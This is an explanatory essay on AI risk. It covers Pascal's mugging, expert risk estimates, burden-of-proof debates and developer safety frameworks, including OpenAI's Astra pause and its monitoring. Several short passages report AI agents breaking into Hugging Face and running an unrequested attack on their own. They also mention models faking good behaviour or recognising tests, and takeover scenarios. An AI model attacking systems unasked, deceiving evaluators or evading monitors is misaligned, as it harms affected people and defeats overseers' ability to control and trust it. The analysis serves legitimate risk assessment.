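One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this and calls it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in a 1714 letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain that the usual version has a serious flaw, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely people describe it. If the invented developer ignored anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, it could divide its 3.4% risk of catastrophe into 1,000 equally likely scenarios and ignore every one.

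Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. An outcome is in the bad end if the chance of getting something at least that bad is below the threshold. The rule then counts the probabilities of all the catastrophes together, so the developer can't exclude them by describing them in more detail.

Another response is to limit how valuable any outcome can be. If nothing could be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days, the mugger's best offer has an expected value of one ten-billionth of a day. But then the value of helping people depends on how close the world already is to the limit. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would have almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that additional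 bad lives matter less as their number grows, so a limit is harder to justify when the mugger threatens harm than when he promises benefits.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the result instead. He defends *fanaticism*, the view that a gamble with any chance of paying off, however small, is better than any sure thing, however good, if its finite reward is large enough. One argument for fanaticism is that it keeps decisions from depending on events in remote places that nobody can affect.

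Beckstead and Thomas show why every response has problems. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give a number of years written as 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but it has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

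Beckstead and Thomas call someone *reckless* if they would accept every swap and also endorse the final gamble, which is much the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. Recklessness leads back to Pascal's wager, because a reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite reward to a guaranteed finite reward of any size. Someone who refuses a swap is *timid*, meaning that at some point no increase in the reward could make up for a slight drop in its probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which most people find hard to accept.

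Timidity looks worse when lives are at stake. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A second has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, so it seems much better. After 1,000 such changes, each saving many more people in the 9.9% case and one fewer in the 0.1% case, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original plan.

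A developer doesn't have to resolve this dispute if the argument for caution isn't Pascalian. A reviewer can check by asking whether the probability is tiny, whether the conclusion depends on vast numbers of future people, and whether the proposed precaution would change the probability enough to matter.

### What current estimates measure

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI, and he wants a pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he says the figure isn't meant to be precise and reflects several basic disagreements that people may not resolve until it is too late.

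In a lecture in Toronto in November, Christiano warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He thinks many people would be reasonably likely to die, but a takeover isn't the same as extinction. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly higher if developers went as fast as they could. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

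Surveys cover more people but often ask about different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's earlier *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares two small groups chosen because they disagreed. One group, the skeptics, consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. A 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers used four wordings to ask about human extinction or a similar outcome. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, one wording produced a median of 10% and the others about 5%.

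| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | AI kills everyone | No date given | About 50% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Year from November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
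| Skeptics | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or similar | Varied | 5% |

These figures cover different events and periods, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. None of them is an estimate of the risk from a single model. Some widely reported surveys don't estimate risk at all. For example, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier development. People with very different estimates of the risk could share that policy preference.

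Even the skeptics' 0.12% is about 12 trillion times the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger's claim. People routinely take precautions against smaller risks. Kokotajlo (2018) observes in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that dismisses mainstream work on humanity's long-term survival without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He adds that it would be naive to give such work priority over everything else if its chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

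A risk can be too large to ignore but small enough to accept. At a probability of 0.12%, building is worthwhile under the break-even formula unless the loss would be more than about 830 times the gain. A skeptic who wants to go ahead and a critic who thinks the loss is greater than that are both weighing the possible loss against the gain in the ordinary way.

### Why some people give much lower estimates

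In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad says he doesn't think existential risk is very high. He admires effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, for its early work on poverty and disease, but he thinks its later claims about existential risk lack that kind of evidence. He argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which people come to focus on dangers that are especially hard to check.

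He also thinks the focus on extinction has done harm by provoking a backlash against AI regulation in general, which made it harder to deal with fraud and deepfake pornography. Pierson replied that AI's other risks seem to attract plenty of support, judging by the AI ethics jobs that philosophy departments advertise.

Researchers can't run a trial on human extinction the way they can test whether bed nets prevent malaria. If Thorstad's standard required direct evidence of that kind, nobody could meet it in time. But some indirect evidence has appeared since the interview. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI systems can coordinate a serious attack that nobody asked for. This makes one step in the critics' account less speculative, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

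Whether a claim about the risk is extraordinary also depends on the probability it assigns. MIRI's estimate of over 90% needs very strong support, because many things would have to go wrong with few chances to correct them. The claim that the risk is above 1% needs much less. Someone who is certain that the risk is below 0.1% also needs evidence, because that is a confident prediction about an unfamiliar technology.

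From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that people are wrong to assume that any imaginable disaster has at least a 1% chance, because probabilities in large systems are often very close to zero or one. For example, the chance of flipping 20 heads in a row is less than one in a million, and the chance of flipping 40 is less than one in a trillion. The post adds that past industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence.

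The coin calculation works because the flips are independent and people know the odds. It would apply to AI only if a catastrophe required a long series of independent, unlikely events, and the two sides disagree about whether it does. The historical argument has weakened as AI has advanced. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano's recent alarm partly reflects hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month.

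Forecasting records don't yet show whether to trust superforecasters or subject experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from a 2022 tournament that had come due by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. People who think the danger is negligible also rarely make a career of studying it, so the experts' high estimates may partly reflect who becomes an expert.

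### Small probabilities and unknown ones

A probability is small when good evidence supports a low figure, as it does for 40 heads in a row, and unknown when the evidence leaves a wide range of figures open. If experts' estimates run from 0.12% to 50%, their disagreement is not evidence for the bottom of the range, though people sometimes treat an unknown probability as a small one.

Disagreement among experts isn't evidence that the probability is near 50%. Not knowing what color a car is doesn't make it 50% likely to be red. This objection would apply to Irving's 50% estimate if it rested only on that disagreement, but he also gives reasons based on what AI systems will be able to do, what they will want and how people will respond. A reader can find those reasons persuasive and still treat 50% as a rough guess.

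Someone who can't decide between the two groups of forecasters shouldn't simply adopt the lower figure. Suppose they are 95% confident in the skeptics' 0.12% and give the remaining 5% to the concerned experts' 20%. Their overall estimate is

0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%,

which is about nine times the skeptics' own figure. The calculation is the same as the one for a safety argument that might be wrong.

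The mugger uses a similar argument when he reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible. But the concerned experts studied the question and gave reasons that others can examine, whereas the mugger's only evidence is his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes. Admitting that an estimate might be wrong justifies raising it only as far as the evidence supports.

A developer may be able to decide with only a range of risk estimates. If the loss from the fifth model is 10 times the gain, the break-even risk is about 9%. A developer whose plausible estimates all fell between 1% and 5% could therefore prefer building to never building. If the estimates ran from 3.4% to 20%, the developer would have to narrow the range, reduce the risk or choose a rule for deciding under uncertainty.

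### Whether the argument needs future generations

About 8 billion people are alive today. If the risk of killing all of them is 1%, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million.

This is more than the roughly 62 million people who die each year from all causes, and it doesn't count anyone not yet born. If the risk is 1 in 10 billion, the expected number of deaths is 0.8. An argument for putting a risk that small ahead of other causes would have to count people who might live in the future. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, consider populations of 10³⁰ or more. Multiplying 10³⁰ by 1 in 10 billion gives 10²⁰ lives, so even this tiny risk would seem to outweigh everything that matters to people now alive.

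That second argument is Pascalian, and it can justify almost anything. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub can use this kind of argument to ask for a free pint without having magic powers, because everyday actions have some infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future.

Several of Thorstad's criticisms concern arguments that depend on the distant future. One is that these arguments ignore background risk. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century. It would then survive four more full centuries on average, and removing all the risk from this century would add only one more. If the risk were still 20% this century but 0.1% in every later century, removing this century's risk would add 200 centuries. The idea that risk will fall sharply and stay low if people get through the present period is called the *time of perils hypothesis*,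 and Thorstad thinks it is highly speculative.

He also warns against confusing the total risk over a long period with the risk in each part of it. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for a billion years, the risk of extinction must average only about 1.4 in a million per century. People who multiply by a billion-year future therefore assume the future will be extremely safe, often without saying so.

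None of these criticisms changes the figure of 80 million expected deaths. But people alive today could also benefit from the fifth model, so counting only them doesn't settle whether to build it. Bostrom's calculation about life expectancy counts only them, and under it a very high risk is acceptable. A critic who says that the loss would be 1,000 times the gain may be counting future generations to reach that ratio, and should say so. A critic can argue that a 1% risk to everyone alive deserves serious attention without counting future generations.

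### Whether the precaution changes the risk enough

A large risk doesn't justify a precaution that barely reduces it. The expected number of lives a precaution saves is the number of people in danger multiplied by the reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Lowering a 1% risk to 0.9% would save an expected 8 million of the 8 billion people alive today. Lowering the probability by 1 in 10 billion would save an expected 0.8 lives, even if the original risk were 50%.

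In the running example, the year's research would produce a test that reduced the risk from about 3.4% to 0.7%. If a catastrophe killed everyone, that would save about 220 million people in expectation. If there were a 90% chance that a rival would build an equally dangerous model whatever the developer did, the precaution would matter only in the remaining 10% of cases. The expected number of people saved would then fall to about 22 million, which is still very large. But if the developer had no realistic chance of producing the test, the size of the original risk would be a poor reason to wait.

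One person's contribution can be tiny even when a group's is not. Suppose each of 10,000 safety researchers reduces the risk by 1 in 10 million. Each saves 800 people in expectation. Together they reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million people in expectation. If every researcher ignored their contribution because it fell below a threshold, nobody would do the work. Voting is a similar case, raised on the EA Forum. A single vote rarely decides an election, but few people consider it Pascalian to vote.

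In a survey of experts, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10% if progress was rapid and 2% if it was slow. If the world's population were still about 8 billion when such a catastrophe began, it would kill more than 800 million people, so the difference of 8 percentage points means at least 64 million expected deaths. Some of the victims might not have been born yet, since the catastrophe could come late in the century. These estimates don't show that a one-year pause would have this effect, because the survey's slow scenario, in which AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers, is a much bigger change than a year's delay.

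### Speculative disasters on the other side

People can also invent Pascalian arguments against delay. For example, the fifth model might be the only thing that would detect an approaching asteroid in time, or a year's wait might start a chain of events that permanently ends scientific progress. If each story has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being true and the future might contain 10³⁰ people, waiting seems as disastrous as building. Pascal could have similarly told the mugger that another stranger might come tomorrow and give an even larger reward to everyone who had kept their wallet.

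As in the earlier example of dropping a pencil, such stories cancel out and give no useful reason to build or to wait. A specific danger with some evidence behind it doesn't cancel out so easily, whichever side raises it. If the developer can show that waiting has a 12% chance of letting a reckless rival launch first, critics can't dismiss this as speculation while relying on similar estimates themselves. Both sides have to use the same threshold for ignoring a danger and consider the effects on the same people.

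We can use the 2026 survey to roughly check the claim that slow AI progress would leave people exposed to other catastrophes. If progress was rapid, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for an AI catastrophe, which leaves about 5% for other causes. If progress was slow, the median expert put the AI risk at 2% and attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. That implies a total risk of roughly 7%, with about 5% again from other causes. Medians don't combine exactly, and the survey didn't ask whether AI would prevent other disasters, but the experts don't seem to have expected slow progress to make other catastrophes much more likely.

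## Telling a justified burden of proof from a debating move

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), which the online magazine The Free Press republished in May 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that society should "take the plunge" with AI. The magazine's introduction quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. Hinton wanted evidence from the people building AI, and didn't think they should scale it up further until they understood whether they could control it. Cowen put the burden on the people who feared AI, arguing in an interview linked from *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) that those who expect it to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case.

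A familiar slogan supports each demand. One is "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the blogger daveshap uses as the title of a post (*Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*) that mocks Yudkowsky for relying on thought experiments. The other is that whoever imposes a risk must show that it is safe. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, goes further and wants a ban without waiting for another warning shot.

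The slogan about extraordinary claims is a rule for deciding what to believe, and it follows from Bayes' rule. If people start by giving a claim a probability of 1 in 1,000, to reach 50% they need evidence about 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The slogan about imposing risks is a rule for deciding what to do. A construction company that invites visitors onto a building site should first check that the site is safe, even if most sites would not harm them. So someone can believe that the fifth model would probably be harmless and still think the developer must show this before building it.

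### When a burden is a reason

A *presumption* is a claim that people accept for the time being, leaving anyone who disputes it to show that it is wrong. In *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* (2009), the philosopher Douglas Walton considers presumption and burden of proof fundamental to a precise theory of argument. Macagno (2010), who examines Walton's theory, cites a rule from California's law of evidence under which a court presumes a person dead if nobody has heard from them in five years. The family can then settle the estate, and anyone who thinks the person is alive must supply evidence.

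Relatives who wonder what happened don't have to reach a decision as a court does, so they would do better to consider the missing person's age, health and reasons for leaving. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford made a similar point in 2007, when they objected to applying the legal burden of proof to ordinary arguments. A court needs a threshold, such as reasonable doubt, because it makes practical decisions. People discussing a question often want only to become more or less confident of the answer, and it may not matter whether they pass a threshold. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that everyday burdens still resemble legal ones in some important ways.

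Both views can apply to AI, because some people are deciding whether to build the fifth model and others are only deciding what to think about it. Saying "the burden is on you" is justified if somebody has to make a decision and the speaker can explain why the burden belongs to the other person and what would meet it. It is a debating move if the speaker says it only to avoid defending a claim of their own.

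A burden of proof can also keep people from accepting good evidence. Doctors used to believe that stomach acid caused ulcers, and they dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's work, which blamed a bacterium. In 1988, a double-blind trial clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't recommend antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. A FutureLearn course quotes the judgment that scientists had treated the acid theory as a default and placed too heavy a burden on its rival.

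### Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty

Cowen argues from history that nobody can foresee the long-term or even medium-term effects of AI, just as nobody had much idea what changes printing and fossil fuels would bring when they were new. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely.

He also has a reason to distrust arguments that predict extinction. It is easy to describe how everything could be destroyed but hard to explain how a complicated society will hold together. People who keep reasoning about the future from scratch will therefore become more pessimistic the longer they continue, whether or not the danger is real. *Wizards and prophets of AI* describes the same divide. The prophets think a short argument is enough: the superior intelligence is always in control, so people will lose control once AI surpasses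 them. The wizards think there are too many unknowns to project anything confidently.

Cowen then considers the objection that no one would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He answers that people can't choose to stay on the ground. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change that his readers grew up in was ending anyway, so they would face radical uncertainty whatever they did. They could only ask what they would get in return. With AI, that might include cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and a longer American lead. He saw no prospect of international cooperation and thought waiting could mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

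### Alexander's "safe uncertainty fallacy"

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%. He looked in Cowen's post for an argument that would support a much lower figure, and tested three candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

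Cowen might mean that very few things could kill everyone, so people should assume a low risk until they have strong evidence against it. But there have been no earlier starships to judge by, and for AI the estimate depends on what it is compared with. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since it began farming, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander counters that more intelligent species have wiped out their predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. His comparison is shaky, since an early human species could evolve into its successor without the successor killing it. But even if AI were just like the other inventions, a record of 100 harmless ones would only put an upper bound of about 3% on the risk, by the rule of three. That is still too high for a developer who thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as success would be good.

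Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one possibility among many. Someone could list 100 things the aliens might do, only one of which is to kill everyone, and conclude that the risk is 1%. With 200 items, the same method gives 0.5%. Alexander objects that the items needn't be equally specific or likely. For example, one of his own is that the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years.

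Lastly, Cowen might be treating any unproven danger as if its probability were zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. By his account, doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people, so they had no evidence either way. They still announced that there was no evidence that it did, and argued against precautions.

### What survives of each argument

Alexander doesn't quote what Cowen says about the plane, the end of stasis or alignment work. Cowen expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, but he also expects a great deal of bad, so "it'll be fine" is an unfair summary. But Alexander is right that being unable to predict what AI will do doesn't make extinction unlikely. Anyone who calls extinction a distant possibility needs a separate reason.

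Cowen's agnosticism is also selective. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI, he can't foresee that they will be mostly good. If he replied that earlier technologies, such as the printing press, turned out well, he would be relying on a base rate and would have to explain why AI belongs in the same class.

His distrust of long arguments is more useful. He complains about people who rely on a nine-part argument full of new concepts. If each part independently had a 90% chance of being right, the whole argument would have about a 39% chance. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain of extinction, but 39% is still a substantial chance.

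Detailed stories about the end of the world need similar care. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. A story that specific will almost certainly not come true exactly as written, but rejecting it hardly lowers the probability of extinction by some other route.

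Cowen's best point is probably that critics can't assume the world will stay as it is if nobody builds the next model. But passengers who have to fly sooner or later can still ask an engineer to inspect the plane. The world will change whatever the hypothetical developer does, so the developer still has to weigh the downsides of a delay against how much it would reduce the risk.

### Ignorance isn't evidence of danger either

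Alexander ends by saying that people who have no idea whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50%. His example uses two made-up words and asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". He doesn't apply this rule to AI, but a critic might argue that since nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, the chance is 50% until developers prove otherwise.

This fails for the same reason as the list of alien scenarios. If AI could leave people flourishing, leave them alive but powerless, or kill them all, someone who knew nothing about any of these outcomes would have to give each one 50%, for a total of 150%.

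Losing evidence of safety should only return a risk estimate to what it was before that evidence. If the hypothetical developer discovered that its audits were worthless, its estimate should rise from 3.4% back to the original 5%, not to 50%.

A clean audit is evidence of safety only if a faulty model would probably have failed it. So "there is no evidence that the model is dangerous" means little until someone explains how they looked for that evidence.

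People who are worried can also point to evidence. A reply in the discussion of *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has already made extraordinary progress and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. Others can check these observations and dispute how strongly they support the conclusion.

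### Five moves and how to test them

One common move is to demand certainty only from the other side. In the 2023 interview, Cowen asked for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world, according to the forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. He noted that people worried about COVID-19 or climate change could offer many models, which researchers then tested against data. But his own essay offered no such model to support going ahead with AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of AI risk with John Graunt's 1662 calculation, from London's parish records, that about 36 in every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check Graunt's figure, but nobody can check an estimated chance of extinction that way, whether it is 33% or 0.1%. Both claims should meet the same standard unless someone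 gives a good reason to ask more of one side, such as a worse outcome if that side is wrong.

People can also choose whichever status quo suits their conclusion. The invented developer could call its fifth model business as usual because it has already built four, while critics could call it an unprecedented experiment because none of the four was as capable. Both descriptions are accurate. Readers can test a default by applying the same reasoning to a case where it would hurt the person who chose it.

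The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replies that each generation of AI will be better than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop at any particular point. If the default should be to assume that a long trend in capability will continue, people who rely on that assumption should explain why it doesn't also apply to the trend in alignment. They may have a good answer, such as that a model can fake good behavior in a test but not a correct proof. Likewise, anyone who expects the alignment trend to continue but progress in capability to stop should have a reason for treating them differently.

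A third move treats "not proved safe" as "proved unsafe". A critic might say that because the developer couldn't rule out a hidden fault, the fifth model must have one. The test is to set aside the missing proof and ask what evidence of danger is left. Real models have given some evidence, including the break-ins of July 2026, but it falls far short of showing that the next model will cause a catastrophe. Supporters of a ban don't need this move, because they can call for a precaution against something that nobody has proved dangerous.

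Sometimes a person makes a strong claim and retreats to a weaker one when challenged. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also quotes a much weaker statement, endorsed by many senior researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Making both claims openly is fine, but someone who argued for the strong one and then defended only the weak one would be avoiding the challenge. Alexander suspects that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" works similarly, since it can mean "not zero" to people who accuse him of arrogance and "don't worry about it" to everyone else.

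The test is what the weaker claim would justify. If the risk of catastrophe is 90%, building the model is worse than never building it unless the loss from a catastrophe is less than a ninth of the gain from success. The weaker claim, that the risk is a global priority, could justify a large research budget without justifying a halt.

The last move is to set a standard that no evidence could meet. After Cowen's challenge, somebody sent him a simple mathematical model in which alignment improves until AI becomes better at deceiving people than they are at supervising it. Cowen agreed with its creator that it was cool but not actual evidence. That was fair, but another commenter thought that nobody yet knew enough to build a useful model. If that is true, nobody could meet Cowen's standard, even for a real danger.

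In September 2026, Cowen was asking people worried about AI for predictions that others could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic and that some of it, such as buying Nvidia shares, had paid off well. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful has reason to buy chip company shares, but nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. A standard based on investments would therefore miss much of what these people believe.

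Critics of AI can set impossible standards too. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares of doing so in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a model's friendliness weak evidence about its aims, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies could also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is weak because people have long experience with coworkers who could have poisoned them and didn't, and no comparable experience with AI systems capable of taking over.

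Their broader complaint is stronger. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof, and ask instead for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems. Before the next results arrive, a reviewer can ask both sides what result would change their minds, and whether anyone could obtain it before the developer has to decide.

### Fair grounds for placing a burden

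The person who creates a risk should usually have to justify it. The fifth model can't harm anyone if the hypothetical developer doesn't build it, so it is reasonable to ask the developer for evidence first. The developer's critics may also create risks. A worldwide ban on AI research could require powers that a government might abuse, so people who propose one should explain how they would prevent that abuse.

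It also matters who has the evidence. The developer has the training records and audit transcripts, and outsiders would have to make their case without them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies don't generally make standardized claims about risk that others can verify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Putting the burden on the side with the evidence gives it a reason to share what it knows, as it does for the defendant with the videotape in the lawsuit Hay and Spier describe. But hospitals may know better than the developer how many patients a delay would harm.

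The burden of proof can also be justified by who would suffer if something went wrong. A mountaineer may accept a 3% chance of dying on a climb, but the developer would be accepting a 3.4% risk on behalf of billions of people who hadn't agreed to it. Those people deserve stronger evidence than the mountaineer needs. Patients who would die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either, so critics should have to justify it.

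The burden should also fall more heavily on whoever proposes the step that would be harder to correct if mistaken. For the fifth model, that is usually the developer, although deaths during a pause are permanent too. This reason for placing the burden on the developer is weaker if the pause is likely to become permanent.

Together, these grounds put the burden on the developer to show that the fifth model is safe enough. Critics must still support their own claims, such as that a year of research would produce a much better test. The grounds can conflict. Suppose a regulator wanted to withdraw a model that hospitals had relied on safely for years. The developer would still have most of the evidence about the model, but a sudden withdrawal might kill patients before the regulator could reverse it. The regulator should then have to show that it could withdraw the model safely.

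### Burdens for action and evidence for belief

If burdens of proof are for making decisions, changing who has the burden shouldn't by itself change anyone's estimate of the risk, and neither should raising the stakes. The developer's estimate should stay at 3.4% and the more suspicious person's at 20%, whoever has to prove the case.

Who has the burden doesn't always affect the decision either. If the loss from a catastrophe is equal to the gain from success, or 100 times as large, both estimates fall on the same side of the break-even risk and lead to the same decision.

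The burden of proof matters when the loss is 10 times the gain, because the break-even risk of about 9% falls between the two estimates. If nobody can show which estimate is better, whoever has the burden will fail, whether the developer must prove that the risk is below 9% or critics must prove that it is above. The developer therefore builds the model only if the critics have the burden, even though the evidence is the same in both cases. Bodlović (2020) makes a related distinction between practical presumptions, which guide action, and cognitive ones, which guide belief, and argues that they involve different conceptions of the burden of proof.

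Action and belief aren't completely separate, because the burden of proof can affect how hard people look for evidence. If critics bear the whole burden, the developer has less reason to search for faults in its own model. Everyone might then think the model is safer than they would after a proper search, even though their beliefs fit the available evidence.

People therefore shouldn't describe a decision that depended on the burden of proof as a finding about the model's safety. If the developer waits because it couldn't prove its case, it hasn't discovered that the fifth model is dangerous. It also shouldn't tell the public that the model is safe if it goes ahead because its critics couldn't prove their case.

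## Assigning the burden to developers, and what would meet it

If developers mainly bear the burden of proof, someone has to decide what they must show, to whom, and before which step. As of December 2026, the AI rules that come closest to requiring proof of safety in advance are ones developers wrote for themselves.

### Acting when a company can't rule out a danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. It worried that the model might substantially help people with only basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model, and it treated that as reason enough to act. It added security against theft of the model and filters that blocked a narrow range of questions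 about weapons. It might remove these protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

This precaution was fairly easy for Anthropic to take, because the company could still release the model and few customers ask about such weapons. OpenAI had to apply a similar rule in August 2026, when more was at stake.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A capability qualifies only if it creates a plausible risk of killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or of causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Each capability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. If OpenAI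 hasn't yet specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, it is supposed to halt further development.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. A model can reach that level if, without human help, it finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and works out how to exploit them. OpenAI tightened its security and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

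OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and was still holding its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff bear the burden of proof when the monitors raise an alarm about a critical security boundary. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

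By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) supports this partly with test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When an automated reviewer rejected one of its actions, Astra never tried to get around the rejection. OpenAI had also added monitors that could stop the model during use. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28, three weeks after announcing that it couldn't rule out the danger.

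The rule clearly affected what OpenAI did, since the company delayed an important model at considerable expense. But some of the evidence came from behavioral tests, and Astra often recognizes when it is being tested.

### When the company is also the judge

OpenAI's framework puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, and the default for a dangerous model is not to proceed. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A group of OpenAI leaders assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. The people who must be convinced therefore work for or govern the company that wants to proceed.

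This matters most when a rule is unclear. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against misalignment. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it hadn't shown it could do. The framework's requirement contains no such condition, but the description of the risk next to it mentions long-range autonomy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July operated on their own for days, so they seemed to meet even OpenAI's condition.

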